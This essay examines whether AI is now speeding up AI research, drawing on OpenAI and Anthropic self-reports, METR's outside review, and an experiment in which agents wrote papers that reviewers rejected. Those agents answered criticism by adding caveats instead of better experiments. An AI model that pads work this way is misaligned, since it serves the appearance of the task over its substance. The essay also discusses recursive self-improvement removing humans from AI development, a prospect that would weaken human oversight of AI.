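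People had still chosen the types of puzzle and the formula for the reward, and the method needs a computer that can check each answer. *R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, describes a method without such a check. One copy of a model set mathematics questions, another answered each question several times, and the most common answer was treated as correct. The models they tested improved, but as the questions became harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent, so the model was increasingly training on wrong answers. SEAL, which wrote its own training notes, avoided this problem only because people supplied the questions used to test the notes.

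### The claim that AI now improves AI

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", as it had planned. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with uncertain outcomes.

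Anthropic published its own measurements eleven days later. It rates research and development work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February, and that more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above.

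None of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5, the level that requires self-direction. At AL5, the system would have to identify the problem, decide what to do, test a solution and put it into use. A system at AL4 can work for a long time, but a person still supplies the problem.

Both companies were reporting on themselves. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic based its index on internal documents and Slack messages, and acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI work is a risk.

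METR provided an outside check in November, after 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment for its work, but the companies give it access to their models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80 per cent of it to AI, but is very uncertain about that figure. If these effects add up, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

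METR gave little weight to employees' own impressions. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. Even if each user were right about their own tasks, the company would not move 12 times as fast, because it would still have to wait for work other than coding.

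The claim that AI is speeding up AI development therefore has better support than it had in September, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster too. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

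Some commentators expect this to change soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in this conclusion. Infobae reports that AI mainly assisted researchers at Anthropic, with signs that fully autonomous contributions would become more important. Extrapolating to full recursive self-improvement means assuming that AI can take over the remaining human steps as readily as it took over coding.

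### Research with and without a fixed score

Agents can do some research well when people define success, as an experiment from April 2026 shows. Anthropic asked Claude agents to train a strong model using only the guidance of a weaker one, which is a problem in AI safety. A score of 0 per cent means that the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100 per cent means that it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week, and the agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while Claude designed the experiments, according to Winsome Marketing, a marketing company that summarised the results. The findings did not transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models.

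Agents did much worse without a fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked an author from each team to review the results as conference submissions. These are the six-day trials that Buntz compared with the ARC games. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had chips for experiments and $3,000 to spend on calls to the model. They could not find the papers' answers on the internet.

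The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

Most of the problems concerned self-direction. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' own, but abandoned them after small tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent. A separate reviewing agent in the software read only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing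 better experiments.

In this last failure, the criticism was available and largely right. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer able to judge research reliably might provide the reward in training, which could lead to quick progress. However, both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewing agent recognises good work or rejects everything.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same problems, so the harness was probably not the main cause. They plan to test newer models, which might do better.

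A model's choice of what to work on is hard to test because experts disagree about what is worth doing. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests judgement about which AI safety research is worthwhile. Mowshowitz wrote in November that once a shortcut is removed, scores have declined over time, in some cases to below chance. He notes that the "right" answers may just be opinions that newer models don't share.

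### Whether training a successor counts as learning

According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. The smaller model learned, but Sol's own weights did not change, so the result is not evidence that Sol itself learned.

This answer depends on a way to tell a successor from the original. Suppose a model writes exercises from its day's work, trains on them overnight and replaces its old weights with the new ones. Most people would say it had learned. Now suppose the software saves the new weights under another version number and deletes the old file. The calculation is the same, so the new version number doesn't affect whether the model learned.

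It seems more relevant whether the new model starts from the old one's weights, and whether it gains something from the old one's experience. Both are true of the overnight example. The connection is weaker if a developer trains a new network from scratch on material that an older model selected. If the older model only wrote code that made training faster, the new one may gain nothing from the older model's experience. The 26 per cent figure in Anthropic's index doesn't distinguish between these cases.

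One could instead count the whole series of models as the learner, just as biologists say that a species adapts although no animal rewrites its own genes. At present, that learner has to include the engineers, because they choose the goals and decide when to train the next version. If AI took over those decisions too, the series might direct its own learning, even if no single version kept anything from one conversation to the next.
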